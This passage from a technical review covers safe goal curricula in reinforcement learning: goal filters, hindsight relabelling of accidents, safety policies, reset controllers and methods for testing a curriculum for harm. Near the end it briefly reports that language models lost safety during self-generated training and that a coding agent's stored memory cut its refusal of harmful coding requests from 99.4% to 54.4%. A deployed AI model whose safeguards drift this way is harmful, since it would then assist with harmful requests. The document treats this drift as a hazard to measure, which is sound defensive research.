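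Cao, Yan and colleagues (2024) describe almost the same case in *Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning for Safety-Critical Tasks with Recovery Policy*, where a glass bottle blocks the path of a robot moving an object. They added obstacles to simulated robot-arm tasks and trained policies on recorded attempts. In one pushing task, a goal-reaching method without constraints succeeded 78.3% of the time, with an average constraint-violation cost of 1.49 per attempt. Their method, which hands control to a recovery policy when it predicts a violation, succeeded 96.7% of the time with an average cost of 0.98. The goals were ordinary target positions, so a goal filter would have prevented few if any of these violations.

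The safer policy was also more successful, since collisions tended to stop the arm from finishing the task. A designer can't count on safety and success going together at the bench, where the block may knock over a light glass without slowing down.

### Accidents that become training goals

Hindsight relabelling takes its goals from what happened during an attempt, so it bypasses the sampler. *GCHR* (2025) gives the usual rule. In an attempt with states s₀ to s_T, the program can relabel the step at time t with any goal in the set

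$$\mathcal{G}_t = \{\phi(s_{t'}) : t \le t' \le T\}$$

Suppose an attempt lasts 100 steps, and the glass hits the floor at step 61 and stays there. Of the 80 states that follow step 20, 40 have the glass on the floor. If the program picks one of the 80 at random and uses the glass's position in that state as the new goal, step 20 has a 50% chance of becoming part of a successful example of "glass on the floor".

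*Hindsight Task Relabelling* (2021) describes relabelling as an implicit curriculum that starts with goals random actions can reach and moves towards the intended ones. Random actions can also cause accidents, so accidents can enter this second curriculum early.

Skew-Fit can relabel a step from one attempt with a goal from another. Pong and colleagues replace the goal of a training step, with probability 0.5, with one drawn from the distribution that favours rare states. In the earlier three-outcome example, the full correction made broken glasses a third of that distribution. If the filter checks only the goals sent to the arm, about 17% of training steps will still use a broken glass as the goal. Most of those steps come from attempts in which the glass stayed intact, so the arm probably learns less from them than it would from deliberate practice.

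The closest experimental evidence comes from *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (Matthews, Jackson and colleagues, 2026). Its network, LEO, outputs values for every goal on a fixed list, so each step of experience trains all of them. With 512 goals in a survival game, this slowed training by only 34% compared with learning one goal at a time. A filter on the sampler would affect what the agent experiences, but the network would still train on every goal on the list.

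Matthews and colleagues also combine LEO with an ordinary goal-conditioned network. They report that the agent can reach a hard goal by chance while pursuing something else, even if it has never reached that goal on command. LEO then forms a rough estimate of how to get there, which is sometimes good enough for the agent to succeed when the sampler later sets that goal. They present this as a strength of the method. They didn't ban any goals, so we can only infer that an agent would learn a banned goal in the same way.

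Relabelling can also reward a harmful route to a harmless goal. Suppose the arm tries to push the block to the left end of the bench but sweeps it into the front corner instead, breaking the glass on the way. The program relabels the attempt as a success for the goal "block at the front corner". Even a perfect goal filter would accept the new label, and the arm would learn to take that route again.

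### Learning a banned goal from its neighbours

Because the policy uses one network for all goals, practice on some goals changes its behaviour on others. Florensa and colleagues rely on this in Goal GAN, assuming that a policy trained on enough goals in an area will learn to interpolate to the rest of it.

Suppose the glass always stands in the middle of the bench, and the filter bans only the goal "block where the glass stands". The arm still practises placing the block on every side of that spot. If a user then enters the banned position as a goal, the arm will probably push the block there and knock the glass over.

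No published experiment appears to test a banned goal surrounded by permitted ones, so this too is an inference. Related evidence suggests that such policies generalise beyond their training. In *Hindsight Relabeling is All You Need for Reach-Avoid Learning*, Li and Zitnik (2025) trained a policy that receives a list of regions to avoid along with its goal, and it coped with numbers and sizes of regions not seen in training.

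Interpolation should be less of a problem for "glass on the floor", because the arm has not practised moving the glass to any position beyond the edge. But a policy that has learned to slide the glass to targets closer and closer to the edge may keep pushing when given a target beyond it.

The designer can apply the filter to goals that users enter as well as to those the sampler proposes. This blocks requests for the filtered goals but leaves the skill of reaching them in the network, so a program that sends goals directly to the policy can still use it.

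### Filtering relabelled goals

The simplest defence against learning from accidents is to filter relabelled goals too. Cao and colleagues' program relabels an attempt only if its final state is outside the unsafe area, and otherwise keeps the original goal. This rule would prevent relabelling when a glass ends up on the floor. It can miss temporary harm, because it checks only the final state and the new goal may come from an earlier one. If the arm strikes someone's hand and then withdraws, the gripper's position at impact could still become a training goal.

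A stricter rule would check the new goal and everything that happened on the way to it. Let h(g) be 1 if the filter rejects goal g and 0 otherwise, and let c_k be the cost at step k. The program would then relabel step t with the goal φ(s_t′) only if

$$h(\phi(s_{t'})) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_{k=t}^{t'} c_k = 0$$

The second condition stops the program from counting the sweep into the front corner as a success. This rule follows from the definitions, but no experiment has tested it. It would discard a lot of data while the arm is clumsy. LEO has no relabelling step to filter, so the designer would have to remove banned goals from its list of outputs.

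Li and Zitnik keep the bad examples and label them as failures. Their program makes two copies of each recorded attempt, with identical states and actions. One copy, labelled 1, lists regions that the path happened to miss, and the other, labelled 0, lists regions that it crossed. After training, the policy always receives the label 1. In one test with unfamiliar regions, this method's normalised cost was 35.7% lower than that of the best competing method, which had trained on those regions.

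All the training data came from random movements, and the program chose which regions to avoid afterwards. A bench robot could therefore learn to avoid a glass by moving around an empty bench. However, Li and Zitnik treat avoidance as a preference to balance against reaching the goal, so their method alone is too weak to prevent serious harms.

### A safety policy trained in advance

Filtering the training data does nothing to protect the glass during an attempt. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues protect the agent with a second policy that receives no goal and has the single job of keeping the system out of trouble. Their method works as follows:

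1. The safety policy trains in simulation, where it can start from any state, including ones close to failure. It earns reward for returning to a set of stable states. Training took 2 million steps for a pole balanced on a cart and 2.5 million for a drone.
2. The program freezes the safety policy and starts training a goal-conditioned policy from scratch. At each step, both policies suggest an action.
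3. The program estimates how many steps the safety policy would need to get back to a stable state, averaged over the worst 10% of predicted outcomes. If the number is too high, or the predicted path comes too close to failure, the safety policy takes control.
4. The goal-conditioned policy gets control back when its own suggested action looks safe enough.

For the cart, the best compromise was to hand control to the safety policy above 70 steps and take it back below 30. Using 30 for both thresholds prevented all mistakes, but the agent reached few of its goals. Using 70 for both was very unsafe. The drone was safest with equal thresholds, so a designer can't assume that settings for one robot will suit another.

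The worst training run for the cart had 27 mistakes in 500,000 steps, and the worst for the drone had 7 in one million steps. Some runs had none. The agent reached almost as many goals as an ordinary learner on the drone, but on the cart it succeeded about 70% of the time, compared with 98% for the ordinary learner. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues explain that some goals were near the ends of the track, and the safety policy kept the cart away from those areas.

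How well a safety policy prevents mistakes depends heavily on its advance training. One safety policy for the cart allowed no mistakes in three runs, while the worst allowed more than 25. At the 70 and 30 settings, every cart mistake happened after the safety policy had taken control, so the program had switched too late. In a typical failure, the networks' risk estimates differed widely just beforehand. The program could therefore also switch when the estimates differ widely.

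The method needs a simulator and a continuous measure of how close the system is to failure. It also assumes that the robot moves by the same rules everywhere, which would be false on a bench with a wet patch.

### A teacher with reset controllers

In Leave No Trace, described earlier, the agent learns its own way back to safety. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* (Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues, 2020) instead assumes that the designer already has controllers that can rescue the agent. A program called the teacher decides which controller to use at each stage of training. The curriculum is a sequence of these safeguards, and the agent, called the student, has only one task.

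Each safeguard consists of a set of trigger states and a rule for where to put the student when it enters one. The student can't do damage during training if the trigger states include every unsafe state and no single action can take the student from outside the trigger set to an unsafe state. At the bench, it would not be enough to trigger the safeguard only when the gripper comes within 10 centimetres of the glass, because the arm could push the block into the glass from further away. The trigger set would also have to include states with the block near the glass.

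A student that is always rescued might come to depend on it. The teacher therefore limits both the expected number of rescues per attempt, τ, and the expected number of failures despite the safeguard, κ′. If the task itself allows κ failures, then a student that meets both limits will also be safe without the teacher, provided that

$$\tau + \kappa' \le \kappa$$

The reason is that, in the worst case, every rescue would have been an accident.

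In one experiment, the student had to land a simulated spacecraft on a flat pad surrounded by rough ground that it couldn't sense. The safeguards were two funnel-shaped limits on its approach, one narrow and one wide. The teacher learned to start with the narrow funnel and then switch to the wide one. Each row of the table is an average over ten students.

| Safeguard in training | Failures in training | Success afterwards | Failure afterwards |
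|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,228.8 | 90.1% | 7.9% |
| Narrow funnel | 1.0 | 72.4% | 30.0% |
| Wide funnel | 3.4 | 81.4% | 17.6% |
| Narrow, then wide | 1.6 | 88.4% | 10.5% |

The sequence prevented almost all the training failures and lowered final success only slightly. Either funnel alone did clearly worse, because the narrow one kept the student from seeing much of the environment and the wide one slowed learning. Safe training doesn't guarantee a safe policy, since about one landing in ten still failed after the safeguards were removed (last column).

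In a second test, on a grid with icy lakes, the teacher's sequence also produced better students than training without safeguards. The teacher needed 30 earlier students to find that sequence, but a sequence can sometimes be reused for different students. The spacecraft sequence also worked for students with noisy sensors or a smaller network.

### Constraints across several models of the world

Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, have the robot test a policy in simulation before each attempt. The robot doesn't know exactly how its surroundings respond to its actions, so the program draws M different models that fit its prior knowledge and the data so far. It then accepts a policy π only if the expected cost J_c is low enough in every one of them:

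$$J_c(\pi, f^m) \le d - \Delta \quad \text{for } m = 1, \dots, M$$

Here f^m is the m-th model, d is the cost limit and Δ is a safety margin. In an invented example, five models predict costs of 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.22 for a policy that moves the block past the glass. The average of 0.06 would satisfy a limit of 0.1, but the program rejects the policy because the fifth model's prediction exceeds that limit.

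Vignola and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the true expected cost stays within the limit in every training episode. The proof requires a known bound on the initial model's error, at least one policy that is safe under every model the bound allows, and enough sampled models for one of them to be close to the true model. The margin Δ in the proof grows with the square of the number of steps in an episode.

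In two simulated balancing tasks, 30 models were enough to keep the cost within its limit and reach near-optimal performance. A version that applied the limit only to the average model exceeded it in both tasks. For a real remote-controlled race car, Vignola and colleagues used five neural networks as the models, which the proof doesn't cover. They first collected 25,000 steps (about seven minutes at 60 steps per second) of driving with a safe but mediocre policy. Over the next 75 episodes, the car improved while its collision cost stayed within the limit, which allowed light contact with the tyres used as obstacles.

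The guarantee covers only the expected total cost. Like other limits on averages, it permits an occasional broken glass.

### What each method needs and costs

| Method | Needed in advance | Effect on learning |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering relabelled goals | A filter that can judge states and recorded costs | Less training data, especially early on; no measured figure |
| Safety policy | A simulator, a measure of distance to failure, and 2 to 2.5 million practice steps | Success of 70% instead of 98% on the cart; almost no loss on the drone |
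| Reset controllers | Working rescue controllers and the states that trigger them | Success of 88.4% instead of 90.1% in landing; earlier students needed to find the sequence |
| Sampled models | An initial model with bounded error and a policy known to be safe | Near-optimal results in simple tasks; more computing per attempt |

The figures come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the methods. For a bench robot with a good simulator, the safety policy is probably the easiest to combine with a goal sampler, since Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues have already used it with thousands of changing goals. If a simple controller can reliably lift the arm away from the glass, reset controllers need less preparation. Filtering relabelled goals adds little overhead to any of the other methods, but it can't replace them.

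### Whether constraints make the goal filter redundant

It is reasonable to argue for dropping the goal filter if a constraint always prevents the arm from breaking the glass, whether the goal was harmful, the route was careless or the action was random. The filter would then prevent no further damage during training, and it might reject useful goals by mistake. Some samplers would also stop proposing the harmful goal without a filter. If the constraint stops every attempt at "glass on the floor", the success rate is zero, so a sampler that only chooses goals within a difficulty band would exclude it.

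A state that the arm reached once by accident and can never reach again stays rare, so a sampler that favours rarity may keep choosing it unless the sampler also checks whether the arm can reach it. This could waste practice, as the cart experiment shows. The sampler in that experiment drew goals uniformly and ignored the safety policy, so the agent kept attempting goals near the ends of the track that the policy wouldn't let it reach.

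Real constraints also fail sometimes, and harmful goals test them more often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the constraint fails once in every 1,000 times the arm heads for the glass. The arm does this in every attempt at a harmful goal and in 1% of other attempts. If 10% of 100,000 attempts have harmful goals, the expected number of broken glasses is

$$\frac{10{,}000}{1{,}000} + \frac{0.01 \times 90{,}000}{1{,}000} = 10.9$$

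A perfect goal filter would reduce this to 1.

Harmful goals can also interfere with learning harmless ones. If a single penalty weight λ applies to all goals, repeated violations on the harmful ones raise it, and the arm may become too cautious to place a block anywhere near the glass. The SCG experiments also suggest that a constraint on average cost is not enough, since violations depended heavily on the sampler even with the same constrained learner.

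The constraint may also be temporary. Turchetta and colleagues assume that their safeguards won't be available after training. A robot arm that has made thousands of constrained attempts at the goal "glass on the floor" may achieve it once the constraint is removed.

A designer who can implement only one protection on a physical robot should choose the constraint, because it also covers what the robot does on the way to a goal. With both in place, the program can count how often the safety policy or reset controller steps in for each goal, and the filter can down-weight the goals with the highest counts. Like other estimates of harm, these counts need updating as the arm improves.

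## Testing whether a goal curriculum is safe

An agent's success rate can keep rising while its goal filter misses harmful goals or its constraints fail, so the designer has to measure harm separately. The test has four steps: define which goals and states are harmful, put hazards in a simulator, count harm at three points in the training loop, and give the finished policy harmful goals. No published study appears to have run all four steps on one goal curriculum, though several experiments have used parts of them.

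### Defining the harmful set

Before training, the designer lists the goals and states that would be harmful, describing each one so that a program or a person can check for it. "Glass in an unsafe position" is too vague to check, but a simulator can test at every step whether any part of the glass is below the bench top.

Some harms can't be detected from any single state, so Prashant and Easwaran label entire trajectories as safe or unsafe. Their example is a vehicle whose average speed over some period exceeds a limit.

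The labels that mark goals as harmful must not come from the goal filter. If the same harm model filters the goals and labels them for the test, every accepted goal is labeled harmless, and the filter gets a perfect score even if some of those goals cause harm.

### Planting hazards in a simulator

In a simulator the tester knows where every hazard is, and broken glasses cost nothing. Different placements test different parts of the system:

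- A glass near the edge of the bench tests whether the sampler turns early accidents into goals.
- A glass in a cupboard that takes skill to open tests whether harmful goals appear late in training.
- A glass between the block and a useful goal tests for damage along the route.
- A hazard that the filter's designers don't know about tests whether the filter works beyond its own examples.

Two comparison runs help to interpret the results. The first samples goals uniformly in the same scene. If 5% of those goals are harmful and 20% of the goals from the curriculum's sampler are, the sampler proposes harmful goals four times as often as uniform sampling does. The second run replaces the glass with an unbreakable copy. If the sampler proposes knocking over the copy much more often than the real glass, some penalty is already steering it away from harm.

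A curriculum that is safe in one simulator may not be safe on a real bench. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) suggests training in a rough simulator and testing in a more accurate one, or in the same one with altered physical constants, as a cheap substitute for real-world trials. The tester could, for example, make the simulated bench more slippery.

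### Counting harm at three points

At each stage of training, the program records the harmful share of proposed goals, of accepted goals and of visited states.

The share of harmful goals among proposals shows what the agent would practise if the filter failed, while their share among accepted goals shows what it does practise, provided that the count includes replayed and relabelled goals. Visited states show the damage, including damage on the way to harmless goals, which neither share detects. Constraint violation regret also measures damage, but it doesn't distinguish damage caused by harmful goals from damage caused by careless routes.

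When the program measures harm across visited states, it should also count the attempts that contain any harm, because the share of harmful states depends on when the harm occurs. In a 100-step attempt, breaking a glass at step 10 makes about 90% of the states harmful, while breaking it at step 90 makes about 10% harmful, even though one glass breaks in either case.

People also need to label a sample of the rejected goals. Labeling only the accepted ones shows how many harmful goals got through, but not what fraction of the harmful goals the filter caught.

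### Ordering the finished policy to do harm

After training, the tester bypasses the filter and enters harmful goals such as "glass on the floor", in simulation and from many starting positions. The tester does this once with the constraints on, to see what a user could make the robot do, and once with them off, to see what skills the policy has without them. This step can reveal skills that the policy learned from a few relabelled accidents or from practice on similar goals.

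A low success rate on harmful goals may only mean that the policy is weak overall, so the tester should compare it with the success rate on harmless goals of similar difficulty, such as moving a plastic cup to a low shelf. If the policy succeeds 80% of the time with the cup and 5% of the time on the harmful goal, it lacks the harmful skill. If it succeeds 5% of the time on both, it may still learn the harmful skill later.

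### Matching the signs to the fault

The table lists the most likely explanation for some common combinations. It follows from how the parts work, and no experiment has checked it.

| Harmful proposals | Harmful accepted goals | Attempts with damage | Success when ordered to do harm | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many | Few | Few | Low | The sampler favours harmful goals, and only the filter stops them |
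| Many | Many | Many | High | The filter misses harmful goals |
| Many | Many | Few | Low | The filter misses them, but a constraint or lack of skill prevents damage |
| Few | Few | Many | Low | The agent does damage on the way to harmless goals |
| Few | Few | Few | High | The policy generalised from permitted goals or learned from rare accidents |

If the filter rejects fewer goals over time while people find more harm among the accepted ones, the generator has probably learned to produce harmful goals that the filter misses.

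### How much harm a filter lets through

Let h be the harmful share of proposals, r the filter's recall (the fraction of harmful goals it rejects) and f its false-rejection rate (the fraction of harmless goals it rejects). The harmful share of accepted goals is then

$$\text{leak} = \frac{h(1-r)}{h(1-r) + (1-h)(1-f)}$$

The numerator is the harmful goals that get through, and the denominator is everything that gets through.

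AutoRT's screening of robot tasks in ordinary scenes gives real values for all three: h was 12%, r was 55% and f was 12%. The leak is

$$\frac{0.12 \times 0.45}{0.12 \times 0.45 + 0.88 \times 0.88} \approx 6.5\%$$

which matches the 14 unsuitable tasks among the 214 that passed. Ahn and colleagues counted infeasible tasks as unsuitable, so the leak of unsafe tasks alone was probably smaller.

Now suppose, hypothetically, that a rarity-seeking sampler raised h to one third, as Skew-Fit's full correction did in the invented example with three outcomes. The same filter would leave

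$$\frac{0.333 \times 0.45}{0.333 \times 0.45 + 0.667 \times 0.88} \approx 20\%$$

so the harmful share of practice would triple without any change to the filter. To bring the leak down to 1% at the same false-rejection rate, the filter would have to catch about 98% of harmful goals.

Even the 20% is uncertain, because AutoRT's recall was measured on only 31 unsuitable tasks and has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 38% to 71%. With the other values fixed, the leak in the hypothetical case could be from 14% to 26%. The calculation also assumes that recall stays the same when the sampler changes. It may not, because AutoRT's recall in difficult scenes depended on the prompt that produced the proposals.

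### What a clean sample proves

Suppose a tester draws 300 goals independently from the sampler and finds none that are harmful. If a fraction p of the sampler's goals are harmful, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^300, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that p is below about 1%. For n draws with no harmful goals, the 95% upper limit on p is about 3/n.

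A harmful-goal rate of 1% would still mean about 770 harmful goals in 77,000 attempts, the size of the AutoRT trial. To lower the upper bound on the rate to one in 77,000, the tester would need to sample about 231,000 goals and find no harmful ones.

Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that didn't appear in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who combine the results of trials, recommends also asking how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects. Likewise, if the people or programs labelling the 300 goals recognise only 55% of harmful ones, the limit rises from 1% to about 1.8%, or 1,400 goals in 77,000.

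The rule covers draws from one sampler, but a designer usually wants to know whether the training method is safe, and for that the unit is a whole training run. Many of the experiments on goal samplers used three or five runs. If five runs are all clean, the exact limit is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/5} \approx 45\%$$

so nearly half of all future runs could still go wrong. Labelling more goals from the same five runs would not lower this figure.

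### Finding rare harm with fewer tests

Random testing is slow when failures are rare. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, studied a simulated humanoid that fell about once in 110,000 episodes after practising standing for 300,000. By the 3/n rule, a tester would need about 330,000 random episodes for a 95% chance of seeing a fall, which is more than the humanoid's training took.

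Their solution uses the failures of earlier versions of the agent, which fail more often. A neural network learns from the training records to predict which starting conditions lead to failure. The tester then draws many starting conditions, runs the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this until the agent fails. In the median case, finding a failure took 3,100 times fewer episodes than random testing for the humanoid and 198 times fewer for a simulated car.

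A goal curriculum already produces suitable records because the program logs every goal and outcome. But the method assumes that the finished agent fails in ways related to its earlier failures. This is plausible for a glass that the arm keeps knocking over by accident, but less so for the glass in the cupboard, which a clumsy arm never reaches.

Testing the riskiest goals first exaggerates the overall rate of harm, so each result needs a weight:

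$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(g_i)}{q(g_i)}\, c_i$$

Here p(g) is the probability that the sampler proposes goal g, q(g) is the probability that the tester picks it, and c is 1 if the result is harmful and 0 otherwise. In an invented example, goals near the edge of the bench make up 5% of proposals, but the tester draws half of its 300 test goals from them. Each edge goal then has a weight of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1. If 6 of the 150 edge goals have harmful results and no other goals do, the estimated overall rate of harm is (6 × 0.1)/300 = 0.2%.

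Targeted testing is faster, but it leaves fewer samples from outside the targeted area. The 150 clean goals from elsewhere show that the rate there is at most 2%, whereas 300 would have shown that it is at most 1%. Targeted testing is therefore better for measuring hazards that somebody suspects than for ruling out hazards that nobody does.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast rare failures before they occur. They estimate the probability p that each test prompt produces harmful output, even if a single try would probably look safe. They convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and use the ten highest scores to fit the line

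$$\log \frac{1}{n} = a\,Q(n) + b$$

where Q(n) is the score that one prompt in n exceeds. Extending the line to larger n predicts how dangerous the worst prompt will be in a larger set. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

To apply Jones and colleagues' method to a language model that proposes goals, a designer could sample many proposals for each scene description and estimate how often they are harmful. This should work best if the proposer is fixed, because further training changes how it responds to prompts. Jones and colleagues also assume that the test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution.

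### Retesting when the sampler changes

The limit from a clean sample applies only to the sampler that produced it. Prashant and Easwaran's safety bounds similarly assume that the sampled trajectories are representative of those the policy will produce in use. A goal curriculum breaks this assumption by design, since the share of harmful goals can grow from one round to the next, as in the Skew-Fit example.

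Shao and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter language models for 200 steps on puzzles the models wrote themselves, and tested their responses to harmful requests every 10 steps. Safety fell gradually over the run, so an early test would have missed most of the decline.

Retesting after each weight update may not be enough either. Shao and colleagues also studied a coding agent that stored lessons from its past work in a written memory. After three rounds, its refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, although its weights had not changed. A designer should therefore also retest after changes to the memory, prompts, filter or goal space.

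Repeated tests need larger samples. With 20 tests at 95% confidence each, the tester can expect about one limit to be too low. To have 95% confidence in all 20 limits together, the tester needs about 600 clean goals per test instead of 300, or 12,000 labels in total. It makes sense to schedule the tests by how often the program refits the sampler, because a fast-changing sampler can drift far between widely spaced tests.

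### What existing benchmarks offer

Researchers have built good simulators for safe reinforcement learning, but mostly for agents whose tasks come from the environment.

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) provides tasks such as driving to a target, pushing a box to a target and pressing buttons. The scenes can contain hazard zones, pillars, moving objects and fragile vases, and the agent is penalized for touching or moving a vase. After each success, the environment places the next target at random. The agent never chooses a target, so the standard scores can't show whether a goal sampler would choose a harmful one.

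*HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) offers six environments based on the video game *Doom*, each with three difficulty levels. The agent sees only a first-person image. In one environment, it must reach the bottom of a cave and incurs a cost for long falls, so it should take the stairs instead of jumping. The simulator runs up to 50,000 steps per second, which makes large samples practical. The paper also includes maps of where the agent goes during training, which are a useful way to present the count of visited states.

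In all six HASARD environments, an agent can always avoid the costs. This suits tests of whether an agent completes a task carefully, but it excludes goals like "glass on the floor", which no agent can achieve without damage. HASARD also gives rewards fairly often so that ordinary learning algorithms can do well, which means it doesn't include the sparse-reward problem that goal samplers are meant to solve.

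Safety-Gymnasium is probably easier to adapt, since Ji and colleagues say a customised environment takes only about 100 lines of code. The designer could let a sampler choose target positions for both the box and the vases. Any goal that requires moving a vase would be harmful, and placing a vase between the box and its target would test whether the agent takes careless routes. No published benchmark appears to do this.

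The closest proposal is selective discovery, from Ecoffet and colleagues. The search algorithm receives lists of wanted and unwanted niches, or kinds of solution, and must find good solutions in the wanted niches without ever finding good ones in the unwanted niches. In a simpler version, it must find as many new behaviours as possible without ever trying one that crashes into a wall. Selective discovery would penalise a curriculum for becoming good at something harmful even if it did no damage in the process, which a measure of total damage would miss.

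### Whether testing can be enough

Some researchers doubt that any test can cover a system that keeps inventing new things. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML that develops a version from 2025, make this argument about open-ended systems. These are systems whose products, such as behaviours or discoveries, remain both new to an observer and possible to learn from. By this definition, for an observer who stops learning today, there will always be a later product that is harder to predict. Let R(A) be the observer's estimate of the harm from product A, and ε the acceptable limit. A safety certificate fails if an early product A₁ and a later product A₂ satisfy

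$$R(A_1) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad R(A_2) > \varepsilon$$

Sheth and colleagues conclude that a single round of testing can't establish safety. They call for benchmarks that change with the system and adversarial tests of the whole process rather than one finished model.

The case for repeated testing is strong, but the definition doesn't prove that harm will follow. A strange new arrangement of blocks, for example, can be hard to predict but harmless. The argument also applies less to a curriculum with a limited set of goals, such as block positions on a bench, than to a language model that writes its own tasks without such a limit. With a limited set, the sampler will eventually run out of new goals, and a designer can search them all for harm in advance.

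Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, give several examples of this kind of exhaustion. In one example, an agent called AdA practised in a simulated world with 25 billion possible task variants, but its results suggest that new abilities were already starting to level off. They want systems that keep developing new abilities, and they think people can guide such systems safely if safety research keeps pace with their development. They suggest human feedback on what a system explores, systems designed to explain their discoveries to people, and safeguards that adapt as new risks appear.

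Hughes and colleagues also argue that safety and open-endedness partly coincide, because a system whose products people can't understand no longer counts as open-ended for them. This helps only if people understand a product before it does damage. Hughes and colleagues describe steering such a system while keeping it open-ended as an unsolved problem, so they make a case for attempting it but don't show that it works.

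The two groups disagree mainly about timing. Hughes and colleagues want safety and capability to develop together, whereas Sheth and colleagues want the risks dealt with before large-scale deployment. Sheth and colleagues also claim that improving any two of speed, novelty and safety necessarily makes the third worse. Their main example is a fast-growing collection of more than 5,400 add-on skills for an AI agent, in which an audit found 512 vulnerabilities. Growth outpaced security in that case, but one case doesn't show that it always must.

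Ecoffet and colleagues think the evidence doesn't yet show whether creativity and control are compatible in open-ended systems, so they offer few confident recommendations. They compare the designer of such a system to the regulator of an economy, who can set incentives but can't specify the products. Their evidence from biology is mixed. Breeders produced tame foxes within 30 generations, but cane toads released in Australia to control pests damaged the ecosystem and left the pests unaffected.

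They propose an experiment in which a researcher runs the system for a fixed time, copies it, and continues the copies with different random seeds to see how far they diverge. Applied to a goal curriculum, this would show how well a test of one run predicts the results of another. If the share of harmful goals stays below 1% in every copy, the curriculum is fairly predictable from that point on. A clean result from one copy is weak evidence about the others if the share ranges from zero to 30%. The experiment needs many copies, because it takes 59 clean ones to conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than one in twenty would go wrong.
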